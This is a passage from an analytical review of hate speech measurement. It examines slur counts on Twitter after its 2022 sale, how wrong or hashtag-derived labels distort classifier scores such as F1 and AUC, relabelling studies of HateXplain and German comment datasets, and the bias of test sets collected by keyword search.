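Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to infer the author's identity more directly. They had a language model read each post and biography and guess whether the author belonged to or supported the LGBTQ+ community. They trained one network on these guesses and combined it with another that looked for reclaimed slurs. In their own tests, the combination had an F1 of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish. A simpler classifier that read the same posts and biographies, without the guesses, had 0.90 and 0.67. The differences could be due to chance, but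 there was no sign that the combination improved results.

The model's guesses about the authors were themselves proxy labels, and nobody checked them against how the authors would describe themselves. Even a correct guess would often not settle whether a post reclaimed a slur, because a gay man can also quote a slur or use it to insult another gay man. The model counted about 40 per cent of the authors in each language as members or supporters, roughly twice the share of posts that reclaimed a slur.

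### Slur counts after the sale of Twitter

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, on 27 October 2022. On 4 November he wrote that hateful speech had at times that week fallen below its earlier level. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, disputed this in *Fact check* (2022) by counting slurs in English-language tweets. In the week from 31 October, it found 26,228 tweets and retweets with a slur for Black people, three times the average for 2022. Five other slurs were up by 23 to 67 per cent.

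The group used a commercial search tool to count every mention and does not report reading the tweets. It still concluded that the volume of "hateful tweets" had spiked. Because the count included retweets, one popular tweet objecting to a slur could have added thousands to the total.

Musk answered later findings of this kind with a different measure, writing that hate speech impressions, the number of times people viewed it, were continuing to decline. Telangana Today reported that average engagement with posts containing slurs had risen from 13.3 likes, replies and retweets to 49.5. The same article describes 4,650 tweets a day as "impressions", although a single tweet can be viewed any number of times.

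In March 2023 Twitter published a fuller reply, which said that "most slur usage is not hate speech". The reply was based on work by the software company Sprinklr. According to The Hindu, Sprinklr had searched English tweets from January and February for 300 slurs and found about 550,000 tweets. Its model classed about 15 per cent of them as toxic. Sprinklr said in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that the others were mainly uses such as reclaimed speech and casual greetings.

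Twitter was right that a count of slurs is not a count of hate speech. But the 15 per cent figure covers only two months after the sale. If the share was the same before the sale, hate speech tripled along with slurs.

The company's figures on reach have a similar gap. Twitter said that each hateful tweet received 67 per cent fewer impressions than a harmless tweet with a slur, which compares two kinds of tweet in the same period. If the number of hateful tweets triples, views per tweet must fall by two-thirds to keep total views the same. In July the company did compare periods, and reported that hate speech impressions were 30 per cent lower than before the sale. PinkNews' *Twitter claims hate speech is 30 per cent lower since Elon Musk* (2023) also gives the estimated share of hate speech, which was 0.012 per cent according to Twitter, four times the 0.003 per cent estimated by its partner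 Sprinklr.

### Slurs combined with a toxicity filter

Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, tried to count only hateful uses. They took words typical of hateful forums on Reddit, and three people rated each as never, sometimes or always hateful. The team kept 49 words with high ratings, after checking that people used them in the same way on Twitter. They collected tweets with these words from five random five-minute periods on each day of 2022. They kept only those with a Perspective toxicity score above 0.7 and removed sexually explicit ones, many of which were pornography.

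To check whether hateful tweets had increased only because people were tweeting more, the team also counted tweets containing "thing", a word common enough to track overall activity. Those counts stayed fairly stable, while hateful tweets rose sharply after the sale.

They also followed 195 users who had posted a hateful tweet in October or November, and found that the hateful share of these users' tweets quadrupled immediately after the sale. That figure is probably too high, because the team picked users who had posted a hateful tweet. If more of those tweets came after the sale, many users were in the sample because of a hateful tweet they had posted then.

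In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) extended the count to June 2023 and checked the filter by hand. Of 100 random posts with a listed word, 44 were clearly harmful, compared with 91 of 100 after filtering. The remaining errors were mostly counterspeech, reclaimed slurs and pornographic posts, often by transgender sex workers.

The estimated number of hateful posts per week rose by about 50 per cent, from 2,179 before the sale to 3,246 after it, while ordinary posts rose by 8 per cent. The earlier study found an increase of about 100 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference partly to one word, an insult about intelligence, which they had dropped because it often did not target a group. The choice of words can therefore change the size of a trend, though it did not change the direction here.

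Total likes on hateful posts rose by 70 per cent. The paper gives inconsistent figures for ordinary posts, but the highest is an increase of about a third. This is some evidence against Musk's claim about impressions. No public data on impressions existed before the sale, but in 2023 posts with more likes did tend to have more views. Likes could still have risen without a rise in views if people became more willing to like hateful posts after the sale.

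These findings do not show that Musk's decisions caused the increase, and the researchers do not claim that they do. Hateful posts had begun to rise shortly before the sale, perhaps because users expected looser rules, and the American midterm elections came soon after the sale.

### When the trend is right and the level is wrong

The studies' estimates of how much hate speech there was differ widely. Sprinklr classed 15 per cent of its 550,000 tweets from January and February 2023 as toxic, or about 9,800 a week. This is three times the weekly estimate by Hickey and colleagues, even though Sprinklr was working with the company and Hickey and colleagues were criticising it. Sprinklr's longer list of slurs could explain much of the difference.

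A count can nevertheless be wrong about the level and right about the trend. Let N₁ and N₂ be the number of posts with a slur before and after some event, and p₁ and p₂ the precision of the slurs. Then, among posts with a slur:

growth in hateful posts = (N₂ / N₁) × (p₂ / p₁)

The count shows the right trend if p₂ / p₁ is 1. Otherwise, it has the same differential error as the counts of #StopIslam. In this invented example, the number of posts containing a slur triples from 1,000 to 3,000.

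| Precision before | Precision after | Hateful posts before | Hateful posts after | Real growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 150 | 450 | Threefold |
| 30% | 10% | 300 | 300 | None |
| 15% | 30% | 150 | 900 | Sixfold |

A slur count can support a claim about all hateful posts only if the list's recall also stays constant. Users who had avoided moderators by writing in code may have switched to open slurs when they expected looser rules. The count would then rise even if the number of hateful posts did not. Deletion could have a similar effect, because a search of Twitter's archive returns only posts that still exist, and moderators had more time to remove the older ones.

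Hickey and colleagues do not report precision separately for before and after the sale, but their hand check limits how far it could have changed. If hateful posts did not increase at all and the whole rise came from falling precision, precision must have dropped by a third, since 2,179 / 3,246 = 0.67. Even if it had been 100 per cent before the sale, it would have been 67 per cent afterwards and about 83 per cent over the whole period. The researchers checked 100 posts and found a precision of 91 per cent, for which Wilson's formula gives an interval of 84 to 95 per cent. If those posts came from the whole period, falling precision is unlikely to explain the entire rise, though it could explain some of it.

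A raw count of slurs is much more vulnerable to changes in precision. If its precision averages about 44 per cent, as it did before the filter, it could fall from 66 to 22 per cent, and the count could then triple without any increase in hateful posts.

There is some evidence that precision went up instead. *Hate Speech on Elon Musk’s Twitter*, an analysis by Digital Planet at Tufts University, looked at the 20 most retweeted tweets on each of three hateful themes and found that more of them advanced hatred and fewer opposed it after the sale. If that was true of tweets in general, raw counts understate the increase in hateful tweets. But the period before the sale lasted almost eight months, and the later ones two or three weeks each. The top 20 tweets from eight months are retweeted much more than the top 20 from a fortnight, and under #StopIslam the most retweeted tweets were the least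 hostile, so the change may partly reflect the different lengths of the periods.

A count that did not depend on particular slurs also showed a large increase. *Understanding antisemitism on Twitter after Musk*, from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), combined more than 20 machine-learning models to find antisemitic tweets in English. The weekly average rose from 6,204 in the three months before the sale to 12,762 in the three months after. This comparison also assumes constant precision, but the models are unlikely to make all the same mistakes as a list of slurs, so the agreement is some evidence that the increase was real.

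In UnHerd's *Twitter ‘hate speech’ has not increased under Musk* (2023), the independent researcher Noah Carl argued that the rise had been brief. He tracked four slurs and their plurals and found that their average use had returned to its 26 October level by 1 November. Twitter's former head of trust and safety had described a trolling campaign in which people posted slurs to test the new rules, and Carl suggested that removing many of those accounts helped to end the spike. However, Hickey and colleagues found that hateful posts were already increasing before the sale, so 26 October may be a poor baseline. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had compared the week it studied with the average for the year.

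Carl also pointed out that people had used these slurs much more in earlier years. His counts include every mention, so, like the campaigners' counts, they can track hate speech only if precision stays constant, in his case over a much longer period. Precision can change over several years as a group reclaims a slur, teenagers stop using it in jokes, or a platform's rules and users change.

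## How wrong labels change a classifier's score

Researchers usually evaluate a classifier on a test set of labelled posts that were not in its training data. As Hu and Lee (2026) point out in *HateXScore*, accuracy and F1 measure agreement with a dataset's labels. If some labels are wrong, the classifier's score falls when it classifies those posts correctly and rises when its errors match the wrong labels.

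### Two classifiers, graded twice

In an invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 posts about Valdia are hateful. The hashtag #StopValdia appears in 1,200 posts, of which 600 are hateful, so its precision is 50 per cent and its recall 60 per cent. Classifier A, which relies on the meaning of a post, flags 80 per cent of hateful posts and 5 per cent of harmless ones, whether or not they have the hashtag. Classifier B flags every post with #StopValdia and no others.

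| Kind of post | Posts | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with #StopValdia | 600 | 480 | 600 |
| Hateful, without it | 400 | 320 | 0 |
| Harmless, with #StopValdia | 600 | 30 | 600 |
| Harmless, without it | 8,400 | 420 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,250 | 1,200 |

One team grades both classifiers against correct labels. Another uses the hashtag as the label, counting the 1,200 posts with #StopValdia as hateful and the other 8,800 as harmless.

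| | Flagged, labelled hateful | Flagged, labelled harmless | Not flagged, labelled hateful | Not flagged, labelled harmless | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct labels | 800 | 450 | 200 | 8,550 | 64.0% | 80.0% | 0.71 |
| B, correct labels | 600 | 600 | 400 | 8,400 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 0.55 |
| A, hashtag labels | 510 | 740 | 690 | 8,060 | 40.8% | 42.5% | 0.42 |
| B, hashtag labels | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 8,800 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

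The ranking reverses because B makes exactly the same 1,000 mistakes as the labels, so the test counts none of them as errors. Against the hashtag labels, A appears to make 1,430 errors (740 + 690), but it was right in 890 of these cases. It flagged 320 hateful posts that lacked the hashtag and did not flag 570 harmless posts that had it. A perfect classifier, which flagged the 1,000 hateful posts and nothing else, would have an F1 of only 0.55 on this test.

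Most researchers would be suspicious of a score of 1.00, but a milder version of the problem is easy to miss. Suppose A's developers add a rule that flags every post with #StopValdia. The combined classifier flags 1,940 posts, including all 1,200 with the hashtag. Its F1 against the hashtag labels rises from 0.42 to 0.76, so the developers would think they had greatly improved their classifier. But its F1 against correct labels falls from 0.71 to 0.63.

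Hand labels can cause the same problem if annotators rely on the hashtag, as they did in the trial round of Vidgen and colleagues' project.

### Removing the hashtag from the text

Deleting #StopValdia from every post before the classifier sees it leaves B with nothing to detect and prevents a classifier in training from learning the rule "hashtag means hateful", but it doesn't change the labels. The test still counts 600 harmless posts as hateful and 400 hateful posts as harmless, and A still scores 0.42.

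Other words can also reveal which posts had the hashtag. Suppose that #StopValdia spread after a ferry accident that people blamed on a Valdian captain. The word "ferry" appears in 960 of the 1,200 posts that had the hashtag, and half of those 960 are hateful. It also appears in 240 other posts, of which 11 are hateful. A classifier that labels a post hateful whenever it contains "ferry" has an F1 of 0.80 against the hashtag labels, nearly twice A's score, but only 0.45 against correct labels. If "ferry" were deleted too, a classifier could still use the captain's name, the port and the other hashtags that people used that week.

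Deleting the hashtag can also remove the only hateful part of a post, as happened when Vidgen and colleagues masked hashtags. Whether or not the hashtag is deleted, a test needs labels from people who have judged the posts.

### Random mistakes and mistakes tied to wording

The hashtag labels are wrong for 1,000 posts in 10,000. Suppose that a tired annotator makes just as many mistakes by pressing the wrong key, labelling 400 hateful posts harmless and 600 harmless posts hateful. Every hateful post has the same chance of getting the wrong label, whatever its wording, and so does every harmless post. The F1 scores would on average be:

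| | Correct labels | 1,000 random mistakes | Hashtag labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Random mistakes lower both scores and leave A ahead. A scores equally badly with random mistakes and with hashtag labels because its errors are unrelated to the hashtag, while B's two scores are very different. The harm done by wrong labels in a test set therefore depends both on how many there are and on whether a classifier can predict them from the text.

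Human annotators also make predictable mistakes. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) re-read tweets from the stance dataset of Mohammad and colleagues. Irish users had posted #repealthe8th to demand the repeal of a constitutional amendment against legal abortion. The annotators labelled many of these tweets as opposing legal abortion, probably because they did not know Irish politics. A classifier trained on these labels could learn that #repealthe8th is an anti-abortion slogan, and a test set with the same mistake would count its wrong predictions as correct.

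Random mistakes can also reverse a ranking by F1, although they do not do so for A and B. Suppose a cautious classifier flags 570 of the 10,000 posts, 520 of them hateful, while an eager one flags 1,900, 900 of them hateful. The cautious classifier has the higher F1 with correct labels (0.66 against 0.62) but the lower F1 with the tired annotator's labels (0.36 against 0.39). The tired annotator labels 1,200 posts as hateful instead of the correct 1,000, which favours a classifier that flags many posts.

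### What random mistakes do to AUC

Some measures still rank classifiers in the same order when labels are wrong. One is the area under the curve (AUC). Many classifiers give each post a score and leave the user to decide how high it must be for the post to count as hateful. The AUC is the chance that a random hateful post gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

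Let a be the share of wrong labels among posts labelled hateful, and b the share among posts labelled not hateful. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that, with random mistakes:

measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b) / 2

To see why, draw one post labelled hateful and one labelled harmless. There are four possibilities:

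| What the two posts really are | Probability | Chance that the post labelled hateful scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels are right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | true AUC |
| Both labels are wrong | ab | 1 − true AUC |
| Both posts are harmless | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |
| Both posts are hateful | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |

Multiplying each probability by the chance beside it and adding up the four results gives the formula.

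For the tired annotator, a = 600 / 1,200 = 0.5 and b = 400 / 8,800 ≈ 0.045. These are easy to confuse with the share of hateful posts that have the wrong label, which is 40 per cent. A classifier with a true AUC of 0.90 would have a measured AUC of 0.455 × 0.90 + 0.273 ≈ 0.68, and a perfect classifier would get 0.73. The order of any two classifiers stays the same as long as a + b is below 1, but the gap between them shrinks to 45 per cent of its true size, so detecting it takes a much larger test set.

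The formula assumes that every post is in fact either hateful or harmless. It also assumes that the harmless posts mislabelled as hateful are typical of harmless posts, and that the hateful posts mislabelled as harmless are typical of hateful ones. It describes the average over many samples, so the score on a small test set can differ from it by chance.

Classifiers A and B show what happens when the labeling mistakes are not random. Both output only yes or no, so many pairs of posts tie. A's true AUC is 0.875, and its AUC against the hashtag labels is 0.67, exactly as the formula predicts. B's true AUC is 0.77, and the formula predicts 0.62 against the hashtag labels, but its measured AUC is 1.00. That is above the 0.73 ceiling, the score a perfect classifier would get, and random mistakes could explain it only by luck. A researcher who knows a and b can therefore treat a score above the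 ceiling as a warning that the mistakes may not be random, although a score below it does not prove that they are.

Recovering the true AUC requires knowing a and b, although comparing two classifiers does not. Suppose the measured AUC is 0.682. Using the correct a of 0.5 gives a true AUC of 0.90, but using a mistaken value of 0.4 gives 0.83. Menon and colleagues show that inferring a and b from the noisy labels requires further assumptions about the data.

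They prove the same relation for the balanced error, which averages the share of hateful posts missed and the share of harmless posts flagged. They also give strong evidence that hardly any other measure of classification errors has this immunity, so a team that reports only F1 can't rely on it.

Later work has tried to relax the assumption that mistakes are random. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) lets the error rate vary from one example to another, but restricts how it can vary. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), which estimates the best AUC any classifier could reach, still lists arbitrary errors of this kind among the cases it does not cover. There is little reason to expect a general formula, because B's score can be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.00 depending on which posts have the wrong labels.

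### Why training can tolerate bad labels

Labels that would make a very poor test can still train a classifier well. In the tired annotator's data, 60 per cent of hateful posts have the label "hateful", compared with 6.7 per cent of harmless ones. Suppose a thousand training posts call Valdians vermin and another thousand recommend Valdian restaurants. About 600 of the insults and 67 of the recommendations will have the label "hateful". A classifier that learns these frequencies will give the insults much higher scores, even though hundreds of its training labels are wrong.

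Training combines evidence from many posts, so random labelling mistakes partly cancel out, and a larger training set can make the classifier better. A test compares each answer with one label, so it counts a right answer to a mislabelled post as an error. Adding more test posts labelled the same way only makes the wrong score more precise. In principle, a classifier trained on the tired annotator's labels could separate hateful and harmless posts perfectly and still get an F1 of 0.55 on a test set that the same annotator labelled.

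The cut-off also matters. If the annotator had mislabelled 60 per cent of hateful posts, only 40 per cent of the insults would be labelled hateful. A classifier that flagged posts with an estimated chance above 50 per cent of being labelled hateful would then flag nothing, even though it ranked every insult above every restaurant post. Menon and colleagues show that the best cut-off for balanced error is the share of all posts labelled hateful. In the original example this is 12 per cent, which lies between the 6.7 per cent of restaurant posts and the 60 per cent of insults labelled hateful.

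In Menon and colleagues' guarantee for AUC, noise still multiplies the possible shortfall by 1 / (1 − a − b), here 2.2, so a team needs more data to get equally good results. Menon and colleagues also assume that the model is flexible enough to learn the frequencies properly.

With a less suitable model, the choice of loss (the penalty that training tries to minimise) matters. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) recommends symmetric losses, whose penalties under the two labels add up to the same total for every score. Wrong labels then add a constant to the AUC training objective, which does not change which classifier is best. The popular logistic loss is not symmetric. Its two penalties add up to 1.39 for a score of 0 and 3.10 for a confident score of 3, so noisy labels can discourage confident scores. In the paper's experiments,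 symmetric losses did much better than many common ones when the labels were noisy. However, the resulting scores cannot be converted into probabilities.

None of this helps when a classifier can predict the mistakes in the labels. A classifier trained on hashtag labels with the hashtag visible should end up like B, and more data will only make it more certain. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses the AUC relation to justify training from keywords. For hate speech, that would require hateful posts with the keyword to resemble hateful posts without it, and the same for harmless posts. This assumption fails for slogans, because harmless posts with #StopIslam were often complaints about the hashtag, while most harmless posts are about something else.

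### Re-reading HateXplain

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) tested a BERT classifier on HateXplain, the dataset in which three workers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal. They had trained the classifier to concentrate on the words that the workers had marked as reasons for their labels. Its predictions differed from 597 of the 1,922 test labels, so its measured accuracy was 68.9 per cent.

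Many of these apparent errors looked correct to the researchers. Two specialists in language processing independently read the disputed posts and found problems with the labels on 335 of them. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, some labelled "hate speech" had no clear target, and the labels did not distinguish consistently between hateful and offensive posts. If the classifier was right about all 335, its true accuracy was (1,325 + 335) / 1,922 = 86.4 per cent.

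That figure is the highest accuracy this review could support. With three possible labels, the classifier and the label can both be wrong. A post labelled "normal" that the classifier called "offensive" might really be hateful. If the classifier was right about only half of the 335, its accuracy would be about 78 per cent. The researchers do not report how often the two reviewers agreed, and they accept that some of the cases may be legitimate disagreements.

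Removing the 335 posts from the test instead of relabelling them raised average accuracy over five training runs from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent. For the run with 597 disagreements, removing the posts would give an accuracy of 1,325 / 1,587 = 83.5 per cent. The average gain was smaller, probably because the other runs matched some of the labels that the reviewers rejected.

The larger problem is that nobody reviewed the 1,325 posts on which the classifier and the label agreed. Every post in the review had already counted as an error, so a new label could only raise the accuracy or leave it unchanged. A wrong label that the classifier had copied stayed in the results as a success. If c is the number of disputes settled in the classifier's favour and e the number of agreed labels that turn out to be wrong, then:

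corrected accuracy = (1,325 + c − e) / 1,922

The review looked for c and left e at zero. If one in ten of the agreed labels were wrong, the 86.4 per cent would fall to 79.4. If one in four were wrong, nearly all of the gain would disappear. The classifier and the test labels probably share some mistakes, because the classifier learned from posts labelled in the same way as the test posts. If the workers often mistook friendly uses of a slur for hate, the classifier would have learned to do the same.

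Reviewing only the labels that a classifier disagrees with can raise its measured accuracy even when the reviewers change labels at random. Suppose that a classifier agrees with the labels on 700 of 1,000 posts, each marked hateful or harmless, and that reviewers randomly change one label in five. If they see only the 300 disagreements, they change 60 labels and accuracy rises from 70 to 76 per cent. Reviewing all 1,000 posts would also turn 140 agreements into disagreements, and accuracy would fall to 62 per cent.

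Reviewers still have good reason to begin with the posts where the classifier and the label disagree, because wrong labels are easiest to find there. If 5 per cent of labels are wrong and a strong classifier is wrong about 2 per cent of posts, independently of the labels, then about 72 of every 100 disagreements are due to wrong labels. Reading 100 random posts would turn up only about five. To correct the score fairly, the reviewers would also need to read a random sample of the agreements, mixed in with the disagreements so that they could not tell which was which.

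### When GPT-4o chose which labels to check

Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful review of this kind for *Digital Guardians*, a comparison of hate speech detectors on 1,592 comments from German newspaper sites. The comments come from the HOCON34k dataset, whose definition of hate speech includes insults and vulgar language. The team ran OpenAI's GPT-4o three times on each comment and took its majority answer. That answer differed from the label in 314 cases, one of which later dropped out because an annotation was missing.

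Three annotators then independently relabelled the remaining 313 comments in a blind process, and the majority vote set each label. This changed 201 labels, 137 of them from "not hate speech" to "hate speech". The annotators split two to one on 94 of the 201 changes, so nearly half of the new labels are open to dispute.

| | Recall before | Recall after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
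| GPT-4o, shown one example | 0.770 | 0.949 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| BERT trained on HOCON34k | 0.851 | 0.855 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0.703 | 0.767 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Perspective API, low threshold | 0.468 | 0.524 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The BERT model found more of the hate speech than GPT-4o before the review, but GPT-4o was well ahead afterwards. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their selective review may favour GPT-4o. The annotators were blinded, so they could not deliberately side with GPT-4o, but its output still determined which labels they checked. If BERT's output had been used instead, they might have found other wrong labels, including some that GPT-4o had matched.

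Even so, many of the corrections were probably right. The other detectors' F1 scores rose too, which would be unlikely if the annotators had changed labels arbitrarily. The size of GPT-4o's gain is harder to interpret. Changing 201 labels in its favour should have raised the accuracy of its original answers from 80 to 93 per cent. But GPT-4o scored 87.7 per cent when the team ran the same prompt again and used the new labels, so something besides the labels must have changed between the two experiments.

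The team had also checked labels without starting from GPT-4o's disagreements. Four people who knew the guidelines relabelled 91 of the test comments. Each disagreed with 16 to 26 of the labels, but all four agreed that a label was wrong in only five cases, or 5.5 per cent. From this, Weber and colleagues projected 78 to 96 wrong labels in the whole test set. That range is much too narrow for a sample of 91. If the comments were a random sample, Wilson's formula gives an interval of 2.4 to 12.2 per cent, or about 38 to 195 labels.

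### How many test labels are wrong?

Xiao and colleagues cite an average label error rate of 3.3 per cent for ten commonly used test sets. Reviews of hate speech datasets have reported much higher rates, but most of them started with posts likely to be difficult.

Xiao and colleagues selected 350 HateXplain test posts on which the original workers had disagreed, but only 76 were still online. Three of the researchers relabelled these, using the United Nations definition of hate speech and two other posts by each post's author, and changed 37 labels (48.7 per cent). This rate applies only to disputed posts. The new labels are also uncertain, because the three researchers' agreement was modest (an alpha of 0.52) and they settled their differences by discussion.

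GPT-4o matched 35 of the 76 old labels and 50 of the new ones. The team had chosen posts to review because people disagreed about them, so the selection did not guarantee this gain, whereas it did for HateXplain's 335 posts and the German comments. But the researchers had given GPT-4o the definitions they used themselves, which the original workers never saw. GPT-4o still matched 48 of the new labels when it read each post without its author's other posts, so the definitions probably explain more of the gain than those other posts do.

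Changing the definition of hate speech can change the labels on a large share of a dataset. *Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) had three people relabel each of 1,600 posts from existing English, French and Greek datasets, again using the United Nations definition. The majority label matched the original for 66 per cent of the English posts, 57 per cent of the French and 72 per cent of the Greek.

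The new annotators agreed best in French, with an alpha of 0.74, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the mismatch there. The French dataset counted as hateful a good deal of aggressive language that did not target a group, and the Greek one was originally a dataset of offensive language. In English, by contrast, many tweets that were clearly derogatory about a group had the label "not hateful". Liartis and colleagues say that some of these differences may be errors and others different ideas of hate speech. Both make the old labels unsuitable for testing a classifier under the United Nations definition.

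| Review | Posts reviewed | How the team chose them | Labels in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eilertsen and colleagues | 597 | Classifier disagreed with the label | 56% |
| Weber and colleagues | 313 | GPT-4o disagreed with the label | 64% |
| Weber and colleagues | 91 | Sample of the test set | 5%, by unanimous decision |
| Xiao and colleagues | 76 | Original workers had disagreed | 49% |
| Liartis and colleagues | 1,600 | Range of targets, about half hateful | 28–43% |

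The high percentages each describe only part of a test set. Across the whole HateXplain test set, the 335 problematic labels make up 17 per cent of posts. The true share of wrong labels could be higher, because nobody checked the posts where the classifier and the label agreed, or lower, if some of the 335 are matters of opinion.

Researchers can now use language models to check every label cheaply, including those that match a classifier's output. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) had GPT-5 mini judge all 7,838 texts in HateBench, a test set of texts written by language models. It disagreed with the human label in 1,066 cases, or 13.6 per cent. In 748 of these, it called a text hateful that people had labelled as not hateful. Nobody re-read these texts by hand, so the 13.6 per cent includes wrong labels, the model's own mistakes and differences over where hate speech begins. If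 researchers replaced the human labels with the model's, any classifier that tends to judge texts as the model does would score higher.

A few examples can show that a test set has a problem, but not how large the problem is. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) found a "substantial number" of doubtful labels while examining errors on *Latent Hatred*, a dataset of posts that express hatred indirectly. One post labeled "hateful" called Berlin the new Jerusalem, reported that more Israeli Jews were moving to Germany, and linked to what was presumably a news article. A classifier that called this post harmless would be marked wrong.

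Hu and Lee propose grading a classifier's explanations as well as its answers. Their score checks whether an explanation reaches a clear conclusion, quotes words that affected the decision, names a protected group and is consistent. A good explanation for an answer that contradicts the label can alert researchers to a doubtful label, but it can't replace correct labels. If classifier B explained each decision with "This text is hateful because #StopValdia attacks Valdians", it could get full marks even for the 600 harmless posts it flagged, because the hashtag was the reason for its decision.

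## Test posts found by keyword and test posts drawn at random

A test set collected by keyword search can give a misleading score even if every label is correct. Posts found this way are hateful much more often than ordinary posts, and the hate is often of a particular kind. The test also leaves out hateful posts that don't contain the keywords. More than half of the datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed were collected by keyword search.

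### How precision depends on prevalence

A classifier's precision depends only on the prevalence of hate (P), the classifier's recall (r), and its false positive rate (f), which is the share of harmless posts it flags.

precision = P × r / (P × r + (1 − P) × f)

The top line is the share of all posts that are both hateful and flagged, and the bottom line is the share of all posts that are flagged. Classifier A in the previous section had a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. For 100,000 posts, that gives:

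| Prevalence | Hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24,000 | 3,500 | 87% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

The classifier is the same in every row. The share of its flags that are correct falls from about seven in eight when 30 per cent of posts are hateful to about one in seven when 1 per cent are, and its F1 falls from 0.83 to 0.24. To keep a precision of 87 per cent at 1 per cent prevalence, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.12 per cent.

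Recall and the false positive rate do not themselves depend on prevalence, so a team with only a keyword sample might measure both on that sample and use the formula to predict precision on the whole platform. That works only if the classifier has the same recall and false positive rate on posts with the keywords as on posts without them.

### What a classifier learns from a keyword search

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) examined a popular dataset of about 16,000 tweets labelled for racism and sexism. Waseem and Hovy had built it by searching for words likely to appear in abusive tweets. Many of the tweets they found were about women as football commentators, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the ten words most strongly associated with abuse.

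Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70 per cent of them as abusive, but when the researchers read the tweets, they found that at most 5 per cent were.

A test on the dataset's own tweets could not reveal this problem, because those tweets came from the same search. The classifier had an average F1 of 80.5 out of 100 on them. Removing 25 topic words lowered it to 74.7, and on five other datasets the classifier scored between 53.0 and 61.7. By contrast, classifiers trained on two datasets that had started from random samples scored about 85 on each other's posts. Waseem and Hovy's dataset also had very few abusive authors. One account wrote 99 per cent of the racist tweets and two wrote over 70 per cent of the sexist ones, so a classifier could score well by learning the writing styles of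 three people.

The kind of hate in a test depends on the search terms used to collect the posts. Searching for slurs finds obvious insults. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compares three datasets and finds the heaviest use of slurs and profanity in the one that Davidson and colleagues collected with Hatebase terms. Searching by topic can find abuse that is less explicit. Only 44 per cent of the abusive tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words, compared with 76 per cent in a Twitter dataset closer to a random sample.

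A test built from keywords can therefore be harder than a random one. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, drew random samples and keyword samples from the same collections, using topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism" for the keyword samples. On Wikipedia discussion pages, their classifier's F1 for abuse was 65.6 on random samples and 52.0 on keyword samples. On posts from the platform Civil Comments, it was 33.7 on random samples and 28.9 on keyword samples. The source of the text mattered more than the sampling method, so some of the differences between the datasets that Wiegand and colleagues compared probably came from their sources. This does not affect the football test, in which people checked the tweets directly.

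### Hate without the keywords

Measuring how much hate a keyword search misses requires reading posts that the search did not find. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) did this for Nigeria in *NaijaHate*. They collected 2.2 billion tweets from users there, and three annotators labelled each of about 30,000 tweets drawn at random. Only 49 of these, or 0.16 per cent, were hateful.

The team had also compiled 134 keywords, of which 89 were hateful terms and 45 were names for often-targeted groups. A third of the 1,607 tweets selected with these keywords were hateful. But 94 per cent of the 49 hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of the keywords, so the list's recall was about 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 17 per cent.

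Tonneau and colleagues scored classifiers by average precision, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at each cut-off for calling a post hateful. Their own classifier scored 83 per cent on tweets held back from its training collection, where hate was common, and 34 per cent on the random sample. A classifier trained on HateXplain scored 84 per cent on HateXplain's own posts but 0.6 per cent on random Nigerian tweets. It gave high hate scores to a Hausa greeting because one word is spelled like an American antisemitic slur.

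Average precision depends on how common hateful tweets are, so the drop from 83 to 34 per cent does not mean that the team's classifier had become much worse at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones. Guessing at random gives an average precision equal to the prevalence, which was about 28 per cent in the training collection and 0.16 per cent in the random sample. The classifier scored about three times as high as guessing on the first and about 200 times as high on the second. A user can still estimate from the scores how many false alarms to expect. The classifiers ranked in much the same order on the different tests, so a test with too high a share of hateful tweets can still help a team choose between them.

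Recall is a better guide to whether classifiers miss hate without the usual words. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, divided 946 test tweets by whether they contained a word from a long list of hateful and profane terms. Their published scores for BERT imply these counts:

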